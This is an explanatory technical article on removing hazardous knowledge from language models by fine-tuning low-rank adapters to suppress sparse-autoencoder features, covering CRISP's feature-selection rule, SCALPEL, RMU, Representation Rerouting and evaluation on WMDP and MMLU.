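# Fine-tuning a model to suppress chosen internal features while leaving benign activations unchanged

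## Background: features, sparse autoencoders and low-rank adapters

Feature suppression by fine-tuning is a way to remove knowledge or behaviour from a trained language model. Developers find the parts of the model's internal activity that carry the unwanted material, then train the model a little further so that those parts fall towards zero on texts about that material while activity on other texts stays the same. The technique belongs to machine unlearning, the study of how to remove specific information from a trained model without retraining it from scratch.

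A typical goal is to remove a model's expert knowledge of virology, so that it no longer helps anyone make a virus spread more easily but still explains how the immune system responds to a viral infection. Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2026) use this example in *CRISP* to introduce a method of the same name, and argue that earlier ways of editing a model's weights tend to damage the harmless answer too. Virology and immunology share much of their vocabulary and a good deal of their biology, so an imprecise edit aimed at virology also damages the model's knowledge of immunology. More precise edits need a finer unit to target, and most of the methods described below are meant to provide one.

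### Hidden states and features

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each layer, it computes a vector for each token, typically of a few thousand numbers. This vector is called the hidden state or, in many papers, the activation.

Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which processes each token separately. Neither block overwrites the hidden state. Both add to it, so that, in the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*,

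$$\mathbf{r}^{(i)} = \mathbf{r}^{(i-1)} + \mathbf{a}^{(i)} + \mathbf{m}^{(i)},$$

where $\mathbf{a}^{(i)}$ is the attention output at layer $i$, $\mathbf{m}^{(i)}$ is the MLP output, and $\mathbf{r}^{(0)}$ is the vector that stands for the token at the input. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. One consequence matters a good deal for fine-tuning: a small change to a weight matrix in an early layer alters the sum from there on, and every later layer works from the altered sum.

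A feature is a direction in the hidden state, or a learned unit that responds to one, that corresponds to a recognisable concept or pattern. For example, a direction is a feature for viral infection if hidden states have a large component along it when the text is about viral infection and almost none otherwise. In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025) write a hidden state as a sum of such directions, each multiplied by its own strength, plus a constant and a remainder. Most of the strengths are zero on any one token.

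Researchers usually assume that a model represents many more features than its hidden state has dimensions, which is called superposition. The feature directions then cannot all be at right angles to one another, so changing one feature slightly disturbs others.

Many unlearning methods push the whole hidden state away from its original value whenever the model processes target text, without trying to separate the features in it. In a sentence about viral replication, the hidden state also encodes grammar, general biology and whatever else the model needs to continue the sentence, and the push displaces all of it. This is Ashuach and colleagues' main criticism of earlier work.

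A single neuron is a smaller unit to target. An MLP neuron computes one number for each token and adds that number, multiplied by a fixed vector, to the residual stream. But one neuron may serve unrelated subjects. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" both when the text concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. Switching it off to weaken the model's knowledge of hacking could also weaken some of its knowledge of the Bible. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so switching off one may not be enough.

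Researchers disagree about how common this mixing is. In 2023 an automated project at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Cammarata, who founded that project, estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in Alibaba's Qwen3-32B have one main function. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that most neurons in a related model have a single dominant role, though some are genuinely mixed. Shone and Dunlap estimated that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of sampled cases. The "John" neuron is compatible with that estimate because it represents its two subjects on different occasions.

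*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token to leave its predictions almost unchanged, and found that the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind worries that understanding part of what a neuron does will not guarantee a complete picture (*AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Hindustan Times).

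The new results weaken the old argument that neurons are useless as units of study. They give less support for targeting single neurons in unlearning, because facts are still spread over many neurons. CRISP instead works with features that a second network has learned.

### Sparse autoencoders

That second network is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It takes a hidden state, rewrites it as a short list of active features chosen from many thousands, and rebuilds the hidden state from the list. With $\mathbf{h}$ for the hidden state, the two steps are

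$$\mathbf{a}(\mathbf{h}) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{a}(\mathbf{h}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder maps a hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ to a vector $\mathbf{a}(\mathbf{h})$ with one entry per feature, and a linear decoder turns that vector into $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$, an approximation of $\mathbf{h}$.

The function $\sigma$ is what makes most entries zero, and it comes in several versions. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. JumpReLU also sets small positive values to zero, and passes a value unchanged only if it exceeds a threshold. Top-k keeps the $k$ largest values on each token and discards the rest. Muhamed and colleagues use JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models. (Ashuach and colleagues, who use the same collection, describe it as top-k, which appears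 to be a slip.)

Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$L_{\text{SAE}} = \lVert \hat{\mathbf{h}} - \mathbf{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{a}(\mathbf{h}) \rVert_1.$$

The squared distance penalises poor reconstruction. The other term sums the feature activations, which favours using few features, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. Some versions, including the one Muhamed and colleagues give, count the active features instead of summing their activations. The SAE in their main experiment has about 16,000 features, of which around 142 are active on an average token.

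The method in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) doesn't require anyone to specify the features in advance. It needs only unlabelled activations and far less compute than it took to train the language model. An early demonstration used a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. According to the survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), larger autoencoders found finer features in that model, including detail that wasn't visible at the level of neurons.

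People interpret a feature afterwards by looking at the texts on which it is active. For example, Ashuach and colleagues examine feature 3745 at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B, which has a label about viral infections in mammals and most strongly promotes the words "virus", "viral" and "viruses".

Each feature has two directions, which are easy to confuse. The SAE reads feature $i$ by taking the dot product of the hidden state with row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$, adding a bias and applying $\sigma$. It writes the feature by moving the reconstruction along column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ when the feature is active. The equations don't require the row and column to match, and they generally differ.

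A two-dimensional example shows why this matters for suppression. Suppose a feature's reading direction is $(1, -1)$ and its writing direction is $(1, 0)$, with no biases. The hidden state $(3, 0)$ gives a reading of 3. Changing the hidden state to $(3, 3)$ lowers the reading to zero, but the component along the writing direction is still 3. Under a training procedure that rewards only low readings, this change would be a complete success.

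SAEs have other known defects. They never reconstruct the hidden state perfectly, and a method that uses only their features misses whatever is left in the reconstruction error. Arora and colleagues also list splitting and absorption. In splitting, a larger SAE divides one concept among several narrower features. In absorption, a general feature fails to activate on some cases it appears to cover, and a more specific feature activates instead. Suppressing a feature labelled "viruses" may therefore miss a particular virus that has its own feature.

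### Low-rank adapters

An SAE shows what to suppress. Making the change permanent means altering the language model's own weights, and the usual tool for this is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, designed as a cheap substitute for retraining every weight. They leave each original matrix $W_0$ frozen and add a trainable product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r}, \quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k}.$$

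Here $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $r$ is much smaller than either, and $\alpha$ is a constant that sets the scale of the update. $A$ compresses an input vector $\mathbf{x}$ to $r$ numbers, and $B$ expands those into a change in the output. The change is always a combination of at most $r$ independent directions, and $r$ is called the adapter's rank. A rank-8 adapter for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 65,536 entries, compared with about 16.8 million in the matrix itself.

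Training starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so their product is zero and the adapted model is at first identical to the original. This is convenient when the aim is to keep most behaviour fixed, because the benign activations already have their target values and training should disturb them as little as possible.

After training, a developer can add the product to $W_0$ and store the result as an ordinary matrix, so anyone who downloads the model gets the altered weights. Run-time clamping instead changes feature values during each forward pass and leaves the weights alone, so anyone who has the weights can skip it.

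### The task

The method needs two collections of text. The chosen features should fall towards zero on the target data, which many papers call the "forget set". The model should stay as it was on the benign data, or "retain set". For biology, Ashuach and colleagues use biomedical abstracts from PubMed, with expert virology as the target set and general biology as the benign set. For cybersecurity, they use passages from GitHub that the benchmark's developers collected by searching for phrases such as "network sniffing" for the target set and "data structures" for the benign set.

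Let $S$ be the set of chosen features, $\theta$ the entries of the adapter matrices, $\mathbf{h}_\theta(t)$ the adapted model's hidden state at token $t$, and $\mathbf{h}_0(t)$ the original model's hidden state at the same token. For one layer, the task is then

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim D_{\text{target}}}\!\left[\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} a_i(\mathbf{h}_\theta(t))\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{t \sim D_{\text{benign}}}\!\left[\lVert \mathbf{h}_\theta(t) - \mathbf{h}_0(t)\rVert_2^2\right] \le \delta,$$

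where $\delta$ is the amount of disturbance that the developer will accept. In words: make the average activation of the chosen features on target data as low as possible, provided that hidden states on benign data hardly move. The SAE stays fixed throughout and serves only as a measuring instrument.

The training objective involves only a handful of chosen features on target data, leaving the rest of the hidden state unconstrained, but on benign data it constrains the whole vector, including those features. If a virus feature is active in a harmless passage about vaccination, for example, it should stay active there. The adapter therefore has to lower the feature in target contexts but not in benign ones, and how well it can do so depends on how much the inputs to the layers it modifies differ between the two.

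The difficulty of the task depends largely on the choice of benign data. Muhamed and colleagues use WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, most of which are easy to tell apart from papers on bioweapons. General biology text is closer to virology, so it makes a harder test and more directly protects the answers most at risk. Both quantities in the formula are averages over sampled text, so they can be low even when activations change a lot on a few tokens. Text unlike anything in either collection has no protection.

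In practice, developers add the requirements together as penalties and adjust the weight of each, instead of imposing a hard limit $\delta$. CRISP's training objective has three parts. A suppression loss lowers the chosen features on target data. A retain loss penalises any difference between the model's hidden states on benign data and those of a frozen copy of the original model. A coherence loss applies the same penalty to a small set of harmless sentences about the target subject, so that the model can still write fluently when the subject comes up.

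### WMDP and MMLU

Researchers use multiple-choice questions to check whether lowering feature activations has removed the targeted knowledge. WMDP is a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, with 1,273 biology questions and 1,987 cybersecurity questions. MMLU covers general knowledge across many school and university subjects. Ashuach and colleagues use the full MMLU to measure overall ability, and its high-school and college biology questions to measure knowledge close to the target.

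Both benchmarks offer four answers to each question, so a model that guesses scores 25% on average. The ideal outcome is a WMDP score of about 25% with no change on the benign questions. A score far below 25% would be a warning sign, because a model can consistently avoid right answers only if it still contains information about which answers are right. A model that produces nonsense would also score about 25% on WMDP, so the WMDP score is hard to interpret without the MMLU score.

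Ashuach and colleagues keep half the biology questions, about 636, for the final test. On that many questions, a model guessing at random would average 25%, but its score would vary by chance, falling between roughly 21.6% and 28.4% about 95% of the time. CRISP reduces Llama-3.1-8B's score from 68% to 31%, slightly above that range.

Scores from different papers may also not be comparable. Muhamed and colleagues test only questions that the original model answers correctly in all 24 orderings of the four options, which leaves 522 biology questions and 275 cybersecurity questions. This removes lucky guesses from the starting score and makes that score 100% by construction.

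## Choosing which features to suppress

An SAE has many thousands of features at each layer, and the suppression loss applies to only a short list of them. Ashuach and colleagues choose these features automatically by comparing how often and how strongly each one is active on target data and on benign data. Searching the features' labels for words like "virus" would be unreliable because many labels are incomplete or wrong.

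### CRISP's selection rule

CRISP runs every document in both collections through the model and the SAE, and records each feature's activation on each token. Write $a_i(t)$ for the activation of feature $i$ at token $t$. The number of tokens in a collection $D$ on which the feature is active is

$$\phi_i(D) = \sum_{t \in D} \mathbf{1}[a_i(t) > 0],$$

and CRISP ranks the features by the difference between the two counts:

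$$\Delta\phi_i = \phi_i(D_{\text{target}}) - \phi_i(D_{\text{benign}}).$$

The $k$ features with the largest differences go on to a test of strength. For each of them, CRISP adds up the activations in each collection and takes the ratio,

$$\rho_i = \frac{\sum_{t \in D_{\text{target}}} a_i(t)}{\sum_{t \in D_{\text{benign}}} a_i(t) + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A feature stays on the list if $\rho_i$ is at least a threshold $\tau$.

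Ashuach and colleagues set $\tau = 3$ throughout, so a chosen feature has at least three times as much total activation on target data as on benign data. They apply the rule separately at each layer, and tried values of 5, 10, 20, 30 and 50 for $k$. For Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, they tried the even-numbered layers from 4 to 14 and from 4 to 20. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32, they tried those from 4 to 18 and from 4 to 28. These settings did best on their validation questions:

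| Model | Subject | $k$ | SAE layers | Most features the rule could choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Biology | 10 | 4 to 28 (13 layers) | 130 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Cybersecurity | 50 | 4 to 18 (8 layers) | 400 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Biology | 30 | 4 to 14 (6 layers) | 180 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Cybersecurity | 50 | 4 to 14 (6 layers) | 300 |

The values in the last column are upper limits, because the ratio test removes features without replacing them. It's hard to conclude much from the differences between rows, because the search also varied the learning rate, the adapter's rank and the suppression strength at the same time, so it doesn't isolate the effect of $k$.

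A small invented example shows how the rule behaves. Suppose that the two collections contain equal numbers of tokens, that $k = 2$, and that the SAE has three features:

| Feature | Active tokens, target | Active tokens, benign | Difference | Summed activation, target | Summed activation, benign | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 50 | 350 | 1,200 | 60 | 20 |
| B | 700 | 500 | 200 | 1,400 | 1,000 | 1.4 |
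| C | 5 | 0 | 5 | 40 | 0 | very large |

Features A and B have the largest differences, so they fill the two places. B then fails the ratio test because it is almost as strong on benign text, which leaves only A on the final list. Feature C is the most specific of the three, but its difference is too small for it to reach the ratio test.

One reason to leave out C is that five tokens are weak evidence that a feature is specific to anything. Another is that a feature so rarely active hardly affects a loss averaged over all target tokens. But hazardous knowledge can be rare too. If only a handful of abstracts describe a particular laboratory technique, the feature for that technique will look like C.

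If the ratio test came first, the rule would choose A and C. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) uses that order, ranking only features that pass a ratio threshold.

Both of CRISP's measures also depend on the size of the collections, because they use raw totals. Suppose the developer collects three times as much target text of the same kind and leaves the benign collection alone. Feature B is now active on 2,100 target tokens and 500 benign ones, so its ratio rises from 1.4 to 4.2 and it passes the test, although the feature itself hasn't changed. For biology, Ashuach and colleagues avoid most of this problem by sampling 5,000 documents for each side and cutting each one to 1,000 characters. Dividing every total by the number of tokens in its collection would remove the dependence altogether.

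### What CRISP selected

At layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B, most of the top ten target features fit the subject well. They include the feature for viral infections in mammals and others with labels about the spread of infectious disease, yellow fever, the shingles virus and identifying bacterial strains.

Two of the ten features are more problematic because their labels concern the immune system, and CRISP should leave knowledge of how it responds to infection intact. Feature 18754 has a label about immune responses, and feature 9953 has one about lymphoid tissue and immune cells. Virology abstracts discuss immunity much more often than general biology papers do, so a rule that compares the two collections will also select immune features. The retain and coherence losses then have to protect the harmless uses of those features.

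More generally, the rule finds whatever distinguishes the two collections, which may not be danger. Ashuach and colleagues describe the target features as capturing harmful biosecurity concepts, but most of the labels name ordinary topics in virology and medicine, such as yellow fever, which is not hazardous as a topic. The features separate virology from other biology but do not single out dangerous virology.

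In the list for layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B, only five of the ten leading features have labels about infections, vaccines, pandemics or health crises. Ashuach and colleagues single out two others as apparent mistakes, feature 4008, whose label describes flowers and their seasonal behaviour, and feature 11127, whose label describes financial crises. The remaining three have labels about economic inequality, ongoing commitments and technical codes, which also have no obvious connection to virology.

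These labels come from Neuronpedia, a public reference site for SAE features. Ashuach and colleagues looked at more of the texts there and found that feature 4008 is also active on passages about viral replication and genome transcription, and feature 11127 on passages about poisoning, terrorist attacks and missile alerts. They suggest that the SAE may have entangled several concepts in one feature, or Neuronpedia's short descriptions may leave out part of what the feature responds to.

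Suppressing feature 4008 could harm the model's knowledge of flowers if the model really uses the feature for both subjects, but not if the label is simply poor. Knowledge of financial crises is at greater risk, because the benign data for this task is general biology and contains little or nothing about them. The edited Gemma model's score on the full MMLU stayed at about 46%, so any such damage was either small or outside what those questions cover.

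### Active features and influential features

CRISP's rule uses only activations, but a feature that is active on a subject may have little influence on what the model writes about it. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), who also co-wrote CRISP, measured these two properties separately. They first identify the tokens that a feature's writing direction promotes. A feature gets a high input score if the tokens that activate it most strongly are among them. For the output score, they amplify the feature while the model processes a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and measure how much more likely the promoted tokens become.

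Few features have both a high input score and a high output score. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, features in the first half of the layers tend to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and the pattern reverses in the last third. One layer-8 feature responds to the word "primary". Arad and colleagues found that amplifying it slightly had no visible effect, while amplifying it strongly made the model repeat the word "school". Amplifying a layer-22 feature for "hair" produced fluent sentences about hair. Steering, which means amplifying features to influence the output, became two to three times as effective when they dropped features with low output scores.

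This standard may not apply to suppression, because steering adds a concept to unrelated text, whereas suppression removes a signal that later layers may use. An early feature that only detects that a passage is about viruses could be useless for steering and still be necessary for recalling a fact about viruses. CRISP's choices for Gemma-2-2B look doubtful by this standard, since its best settings stop at layer 14 of 26, where most features respond to input and have little direct effect on output. Arad and colleagues' results are a reason to measure each feature's effect before choosing it, but they don't show that early features are the wrong ones to suppress.

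*Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (Seo and Kim, 2026) also points out that a feature can be more active on target data while its writing direction matters more to benign data. The earlier example feature, with reading direction $(1, -1)$ and writing direction $(1, 0)$, has a reading of 3 on a target hidden state of $(3, 0)$ and zero on a benign hidden state of $(5, 5)$. It looks perfectly specific to the target, but the benign state has the larger component along the writing direction, 5 compared with 3.

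This is most serious for methods that suppress the hidden state along writing directions, such as the one Seo and Kim tested. (At one strength, their selected directions lowered cybersecurity scores more than random directions did, but also reduced general knowledge more.) CRISP lowers the reading instead, so in this example its suppression loss would have nothing to lower in the benign state.

### Concepts spread over several features

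Feature splitting, which according to *Tree SAE* (2026) gets worse as SAEs grow, causes a different problem for a rule that ranks features one at a time. Suppose feature A in the earlier example splits into five narrower features, each active on 80 target tokens and 10 benign ones. Each has a difference of 70, so B now ranks first and one of the five takes the remaining place. B fails the ratio test as before, so CRISP suppresses only one-fifth of the concept, even though all five features would have passed it easily.

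Absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some of the cases it should cover, is harder to notice. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the texts that activate such a feature most strongly can still all be correct examples. Someone who checks a virus feature by reading its top examples would therefore see nothing wrong, even if the feature never activates on smallpox.

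In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) compared four ways of scoring features for steering in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B. One, which is close to CRISP's rule, keeps features that differ between two sets of texts in both how often and how strongly they activate. For most of the scores, the benefit of adding more top-ranked features levelled off or reversed. They then fixed the number of features at 100, kept the top 50, and drew the other 50 at random from ranks 50 to 150. Some of the 32 random draws beat the original top 100.

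Their remedy starts from high-ranked features and adds others with similar writing directions, even if they score lower. With the CRISP-like score, this raised the success rate for changing a text's sentiment from 45.1% to 47.3% in Llama-2-7B and from 50.0% to 50.5% in Gemma-2-2B. These small gains suggest that ranking by score already finds most of the useful features. A missed feature may matter more for unlearning than for steering. If a method misses one of five related features, it can still steer with the other four, but a model with only those four suppressed may still be able to recall a fact through the fifth.

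*ESSI* (Baker, 2026), which applies to models that generate images, chooses the number of features differently. It ranks the features and looks for the smallest number from which a simple classifier can still recognise the concept, at 95% of the accuracy it reaches with all the features. This avoids testing a separate model for each of several values of $k$. But removing a concept may require more features than recognising it, since one of five split features could be enough for recognition. *ESSI* partly allows for this by setting the strength of the edit with a classifier that reads the model's raw activations. That classifier can still detect the concept through features that *ESSI* didn't choose.

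Other researchers try to prevent splitting when they train the SAE. *C2R* (Jin, Wang et al., 2026) penalises features with similar directions for being active together. *SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli et al., 2026) uses labels to assign each of 70 objects and styles to a single feature, and trains that feature to be active whenever its concept is present. On a benchmark for removing objects from an image generator, the average of its removal and retention scores was 91.5%, compared with 82.3% for an earlier method that uses an unsupervised SAE. SalUn, which doesn't use an SAE, scored higher, at 94.3%. SAEmnesia also needs a label for every concept, which is much harder to provide for expert virology than for an easy concept like "bears". Similar concepts still interfere with one another.

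### Narrow targets and SCALPEL

All of these selection rules assume that the SAE has learned features for the target. That is a fair assumption for a broad subject such as virology, but it may not be for information about one person. Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026) argue in *Neuralyzing the Trace* that ordinary SAE training favours broad, common patterns over narrow targets, and they propose a different kind of SAE called SCALPEL.

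Their argument treats the hidden state as a sum of parts, one per concept: $\mathbf{h} = \sum_j \mathbf{m}_j$. The energy of concept $j$ is the average squared length of its part, $E_j = \mathbb{E}\lVert \mathbf{m}_j \rVert_2^2$. Let $C_j$ be the fraction of that energy that the SAE captures. The squared reconstruction error then contains one term for each concept, plus cross terms between concepts. If the parts average to zero and are uncorrelated with one another, and the errors on different concepts are also uncorrelated, the cross terms vanish and the loss becomes

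$$L_{\text{rec}} = \sum_j E_j\,(1 - C_j).$$

Capturing a little more of concept $j$ lowers the SAE's training loss by $E_j\,\Delta C_j$, where the energy $E_j$ measures how much the concept moves the hidden state. Training therefore favors concepts with high energy. A fact about one person might contribute almost no energy, even if it matters a great deal to someone.

Zehavi and colleagues measured the gap between benign and target variance in a small Qwen model, four layers from the end. They found the three directions along which hidden states from benign texts vary most, removed those directions from the hidden states of the target texts, and found the three directions of greatest variation in what remained. The variance was 3,787,695 along the benign directions and 11,517 along the target ones, a ratio of about 329. If those were the energies of two concepts, capturing an extra 0.31%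 of the benign concept would reduce the SAE's reconstruction error more than capturing all of the target.

Zehavi and colleagues acknowledge that the remainder isn't a pure measure of the target. The comparison also guarantees some gap because it sets the largest benign directions against what is left after removing them, though they report a far smaller gap for a random split of the same data. They don't discuss how the gap is affected by rescaling each dimension of the hidden state to unit variance, which they do before training their SAEs. At that scale, the total variance would be at most a few thousand, so the figure of 3.8 million must come from unscaled hidden states. The gap in the data used to train their SAEs could be considerably smaller.

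SCALPEL changes what the SAE learns. For each target, a second language model writes paraphrases, biographies and reworded questions, and a translation system turns the text into French, Spanish or German and back. The wording changes but the names, dates and titles stay the same. The SAE then trains with an additional contrastive loss, which for token $i$ is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\sum_{j \in P(i)} e^{s_{ij}/T}}{\sum_{j \in P(i)} e^{s_{ij}/T} + \sum_{j \in N(i)} e^{s_{ij}/T}}.$$

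Here $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between the feature activations of tokens $i$ and $j$, $P(i)$ contains other tokens about the same target, $N(i)$ contains benign tokens, and $T$ is a constant. The loss falls when tokens about the same person activate the same features, and when benign tokens activate different ones. The full version of SCALPEL also splits the features into a shared block and a target block, and chooses features to remove only from the target block. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) applies a similar contrastive loss to image models, again because ordinary SAEs let related concepts share features.

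Zehavi and colleagues divide each feature's average activation on the target by its average on benign text, and keep every feature whose ratio is above a threshold $s_{\min}$. This is nearly the same ratio as CRISP's, but it uses averages instead of totals, so the size of the collections doesn't matter. They don't rank features by frequency, so a rare and specific feature like C would pass.

SCALPEL leaves the model's weights unchanged. As the model runs, it subtracts the chosen features' contributions, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, from the hidden state. Zehavi and colleagues prove that the average size of the change to the hidden state on benign text is at most $\alpha/s_{\min}$ times the chosen features' total average activation on the target, where each activation is scaled by the length of its feature's writing direction. A higher threshold $s_{\min}$ therefore gives more protection.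 The guarantee covers only the average, so the hidden state at individual benign tokens can still change a lot, and it doesn't limit changes in the model's answers.

They tested the method on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns facts about invented authors and must then forget some of them. Feature selection is hard here because the authors to forget and the authors to keep are a random split of the same kind of data. With an ordinary SAE, the five most selective features per author had an average ratio of only 1.9, so a typical one would have fallen below CRISP's threshold of 3. The contrastive loss raised the average to 4.0, and the split into blocks raised it to 24.5.

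The comparison covers several other methods. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), an older technique, breaks activations into a small number of recurring parts. Gradient Difference fine-tunes the model to do worse on target examples and better on benign ones. RMU fine-tunes it to push whole hidden states towards a random direction on target text. The table gives the best margin each method reached during tuning. The margin is the average probability of correct answers on benign questions minus the average probability on target questions.

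| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMF | 0.020 | about 0 | 0.020 |
| Ordinary SAE | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.313 |
| SAE with contrastive loss | 0.528 | 0.532 | 0.518 |
| SCALPEL with split blocks | 0.526 | 0.533 | 0.517 |
| Gradient Difference | 0.509 | 0.517 | 0.527 |
| RMU | 0.531 | 0.526 | 0.524 |

The final tests, which repeated the whole procedure five times, gave similar results. NMF and the ordinary SAE could not make the model forget without damaging it, and SCALPEL performed about as well as Gradient Difference and RMU.

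These results suggest that the ordinary SAE was the weak point, since the other SAE-based methods used the same selection procedure and did far better. They give less support for pursuing ever higher selectivity. Splitting the features into blocks raised the average ratio about sixfold but barely changed the best margins. When Zehavi and colleagues removed single features, those with higher ratios generally gave better results, but there were many exceptions. They suspect the exceptions occur because the ratio doesn't account for a feature's writing direction.

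The advantage may well be smaller for the subjects that CRISP targets. Zehavi and colleagues haven't tested SCALPEL on WMDP, and their theory predicts less benefit when the target already has a lot of energy. Virology probably does, since CRISP readily finds virus features in ordinary SAEs. They describe using SCALPEL's features to guide permanent weight updates as the natural next step, which would mean combining their SAE with a training procedure like CRISP's.

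### The quality of the SAE

Ashuach and colleagues list dependence on existing SAEs as a limitation of CRISP, which can only be as precise as the features it starts from. An SAE's quality is usually measured by the share of the variance in hidden states that it reconstructs, but *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that this measure can be badly misleading.

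Language models produce a few extremely large values in particular dimensions of the hidden state, on particular tokens. These massive activations can put up to 99.9% of all variance along a single direction. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well gets an excellent score even if it reconstructs the rest poorly. If $w$ is the direction's share of the variance, the fraction of the remaining variance that such an SAE misses is about $1/(1-w)$ times the fraction of the total variance that it misses. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B reconstruct 99.96% of the total variance but miss 33% of the variance outside that direction.

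Massive activations also distort rankings of features by importance. An SAE can rebuild the dominant direction from many different combinations of features, and each training run produces a different one. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much setting each one to zero worsened the model's text predictions. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 most important features had no counterpart in an SAE from another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. When they removed the dominant direction before training the SAE and added it back afterwards, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 had a counterpart in another run in the affected models.

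CRISP is partly protected from this problem because it ranks features by the contrast between two collections. A feature that helps to rebuild the dominant direction should be about equally active in both, so it would probably fail the ratio test. In the public SAEs that CRISP uses, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, the error outside the dominant direction is typically only 2% to 5% larger than the overall error. The gap is larger in SAEs for newer models, where the error outside the dominant direction is about twice the overall error in Gemma Scope 2 and nearly 100 times in Qwen Scope, unless one filters out the extreme activations.

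Even after the correction, the feature list is unstable for a more basic reason. Across the models that Delisle and Tan tested, only 44% to 68% of all features recur when someone retrains the same kind of SAE from a different random start. CRISP's list of virus features therefore depends partly on which SAE was downloaded. Repeating the selection with a second SAE for the same layer would show how much the list depends on that choice, and would take little compute because selection needs no fine-tuning.

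## Driving the chosen features toward zero on target data

Once a developer has chosen the features, fine-tuning needs a suppression loss that falls as their activations on target data approach zero. CRISP's loss derives from earlier losses that used no feature list and changed the whole hidden state. Feature-level methods share much of the design of those earlier losses and some of their problems, so this section describes the earlier losses first.

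### RMU

Nathaniel Li and colleagues published RMU in 2024, in the paper that also introduced WMDP. The name is short for "representation misdirection for unlearning". The developer chooses a layer, draws a random direction $\mathbf{u}$ of length 1, and trains the model until its hidden states on target text lie far out in that direction:

$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim D_{\text{target}}}\!\left[\lVert \mathbf{h}_\theta(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert_2^2\right] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim D_{\text{benign}}}\!\left[\lVert \mathbf{h}_\theta(t) - \mathbf{h}_0(t)\rVert_2^2\right].$$

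The steering coefficient $c$ sets how far out the target point lies, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the retain loss.

If the first term reached zero, every target token would have the same hidden state at the chosen layer, and the later layers could not distinguish "virus" from "the". Real training stops well short of that but still does visible damage. Ashuach and colleagues gave an RMU-trained Llama-3.1-8B the harmless opening "Viral replication requires host cells", and the continuation soon became a string of small words without grammar. RMU cut the model's WMDP biology score from 68.3% to 34.5%, but it also lowered the score on ordinary biology questions from 76.8% to 67.8%. The average fluency of the model's writing on the subject, rated from 0 to 2 by another language model, fell from 1.24 to 0.56.

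RMU is also awkward to tune. Ashuach and colleagues tried ten steering coefficients between 2 and 1,000 for each model and subject. The best value for biology was 30 in Llama-3.1-8B and 1,000 in Gemma-2-2B.

### Representation Rerouting

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, did away with the random target. Their method, Representation Rerouting, trains the hidden state on target text to be at right angles to its original value:

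$$L_{\text{RR}} = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim D_{\text{target}}}\!\left[\text{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{h}_\theta(t)\cdot\mathbf{h}_0(t)}{\lVert\mathbf{h}_\theta(t)\rVert_2\,\lVert\mathbf{h}_0(t)\rVert_2}\right)\right].$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the new hidden state and the old one. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, and the ReLU makes the loss flat for negative cosines. Without the ReLU, training would continue towards a cosine of −1, where the new state is the old one with its sign reversed, and perhaps a different length, so it still contains everything the original did.

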